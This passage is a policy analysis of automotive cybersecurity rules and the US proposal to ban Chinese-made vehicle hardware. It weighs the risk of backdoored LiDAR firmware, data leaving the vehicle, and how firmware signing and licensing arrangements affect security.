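Carmakers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation 155. It requires them to assess a supplier's ability to handle cybersecurity and to agree in writing which company does what. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the AI itself and sets out how to specify, train, test and monitor a network whose mistakes could hurt someone.

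| Rule | Status | Suppliers | Insiders | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Mandatory where adopted | Carmaker must identify and manage their risks | Listed as a threat to back-end servers | No specific requirements |
| UN Regulation 156 | Mandatory where adopted | Carmaker is responsible for updates | No specific requirements | Treated like other software |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Assessment and written division of work | Left to the company's risk analysis | No specific requirements |
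| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Mostly left to other standards | Mostly left to other standards | Detailed, but mainly about unintended errors |
| China's GB 44495 | Mandatory in China | Similar to Regulation 155 | Similar to Regulation 155 | No specific requirements |

Regulation 155 lists abuse by staff only in connection with the servers that communicate with vehicles. A carmaker could easily meet the regulation without having considered that an engineer might secretly edit LiDAR firmware.

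China's GB 44495 has applied to new models since January 2026 and, from 2028, will also apply to models already on sale. It resembles Regulation 155 but adds specific technical tests. It also prohibits cars from sending data directly abroad, except through actions the user chooses to take, such as visiting a foreign website.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to guard against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components, but these requirements don't yet apply to cars. The EU only has to take them into account when it next writes vehicle-approval rules. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for most connected products, also excludes vehicles and parts that the approval rules already cover. A company may therefore have duties for the LiDAR it sells for warehouse robots that it doesn't have for its car sensors.

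None of these rules depends on which country a supplier comes from. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed to change that with a revised Cybersecurity Act, which would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. The Commission's list of these sectors includes connected and automated vehicles. The Act would bring the EU closer to the American approach but give it more room to decide sector by sector.

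Regulation 155 would probably not have prevented an implant like Duke's. The carmaker would question the LiDAR supplier, check its certificate and secure the update channel, but a dishonest supplier could satisfy the carmaker at every step. The regulation is more useful against a breach at an honest supplier, because it gives both companies a reason to look for weaknesses and to agree in advance who responds.

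### Can a LiDAR spy on a city?

The sponsors of the American bill talk mostly about jobs and data, and rarely mention sensors that fail to detect pedestrians. Representative John Moolenaar calls Chinese-made vehicles "rolling data collection devices" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). His office argues that Chinese law forces carmakers to hand over their data whenever the security services demand it.

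This worry is reasonable for a whole car, because a modern car has cameras, microphones, a record of its journeys and a permanent connection to its maker. Some Chinese officials evidently have the same worry about foreign cars, since GB 44495 restricts data leaving the country.

The worry about data is much weaker for a LiDAR. CSIS doubts such fears in its case study of the industry, and the technical facts mostly support its view. A point cloud contains no readable number plates and rarely has enough detail to recognise a face. Transmitting the data at 3 megabytes a second would also send about 11 gigabytes an hour through the car's own connection, which an integrator that monitors its network should notice.

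Data could also leave openly, as in the Estonian warning, or a customer might agree to share recordings in return for technical support. Detailed three-dimensional maps of bridges, ports or military bases could be valuable, but a government can ban such transfers directly, whoever made the sensor.

The emphasis on data has led the law to regulate modems and ignore LiDARs. This makes sense if the danger is a car that sends information home or receives commands over the internet, but a dormant implant doesn't need a modem or a stolen recording. BIS wrote its rule about a year and a half before the Duke researchers activated such an implant with light, although FDD had already described the idea.

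### The case for and against a ban by origin

FDD's argument for banning Chinese LiDAR is strongest where inspection is least able to detect a backdoor. A buyer that can't rule out a backdoor has to decide how far to trust the supplier, and it has good reason to trust a company less if a government can secretly order that company to cooperate. BIS adds that China has already placed malware in the networks of American critical infrastructure, which is evidence of intent but not evidence about LiDARs.

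Hesai denies the threat and has a commercial motive not to sabotage its customers. That motive would matter less in a war, when the company might already have lost its American sales and might have no choice. The disagreement is therefore partly about how likely such a war is, which sensor tests can't determine.

A ban by origin would still leave carmakers exposed to breaches at other suppliers and to dishonest employees. Chinese companies dominate the automotive LiDAR market, so a ban that covered LiDAR would also leave American carmakers with few suppliers and probably higher prices. The Congressional Budget Office said it could not determine what the Senate version of the current bill, which does not cover LiDAR, would cost private companies, according to EconoTimes.

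Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, supports keeping Chinese cars out but warned in July that the bill would struggle to become law unless its sponsors narrowed it. Li (2026), in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, reports concern that the bill could affect European carmakers and raise costs for American electric-car makers. The bill then covered any carmaker in which Chinese entities together held more than 15%. Two Chinese investors together own nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, so the limit might have shut the company out of the American market. The House text now refers to a "foreign entity of concern", and the effect on Mercedes will depend on how the final law defines that term.

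Most of the industry supports the bill. General Motors applauded the committee's vote in a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Moreno (2026), and unions and parts suppliers are also in favour. Several carmakers welcomed the bill in May but wanted to work on the details, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). Carmakers would also benefit from less competition because, as Stumpf points out, the ban would shield them from some of the world's cheapest and best-equipped electric cars. This doesn't refute the security argument, but the bill clearly serves several purposes. Its original definition of connectivity hardware included airbags and seatbelts but left out the sensor that detects pedestrians.

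### Does it help to build Chinese designs in America?

Some carmakers want a compromise, such as Rivian's idea of making LiDARs in the United States with a Chinese partner. This would keep the affordable design and create American jobs. Its security benefit would depend on who writes and signs the firmware.

| Arrangement | Who builds the sensor | Who writes the firmware | Who can sign an update |
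|---|---|---|---|
| Import from China | Chinese company | Chinese company | Chinese company |
| Chinese company's factory in the US | Chinese company | Chinese company | Chinese company |
| American company builds under licence | American company | Chinese company | Depends on the contract |
| American company takes over the source code | American company | American company, starting from Chinese code | American company |

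Moving the factory makes it harder for someone in China to alter a circuit board during assembly. It doesn't prevent malicious firmware if the same engineers in Shanghai write the code and send the finished file to the new factory, which would copy it into every sensor. The American workers who load the file would know no more about what it does than customers do now. Custom chips might also still come from China.

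The licence arrangement is much more useful if the American company receives the source code, reviews it, builds the firmware itself and keeps the signing key. The Chinese designer could then propose a change but couldn't ship it alone. A well-hidden backdoor might still get past the first review, and the American company would need engineers who understand the sensor well enough to maintain it. If it has to ask the designer in Shanghai to fix every bug, it will probably approve code it doesn't fully understand.

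American law treats these arrangements inconsistently. The present rule allows all four for a LiDAR. If Congress simply removed the exclusions for sensing and firmware, the rule's test would cover anything that a Chinese company "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied", so a LiDAR based on a licensed Chinese design would fail even if an American company built it and rewrote the firmware.

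The original bill's hardware test would produce a different result because it depends on where a part comes from and who makes or supplies it, not on who designed it. Parts from a Chinese company's American factory would fail, as would parts from a joint venture in which Chinese companies held more than 25%, but an American-owned company could pass with a licensed Chinese design. The bill's separate software test does depend on the developer, but as long as firmware is exempt, the American-owned company could keep installing Chinese code in every sensor it built.
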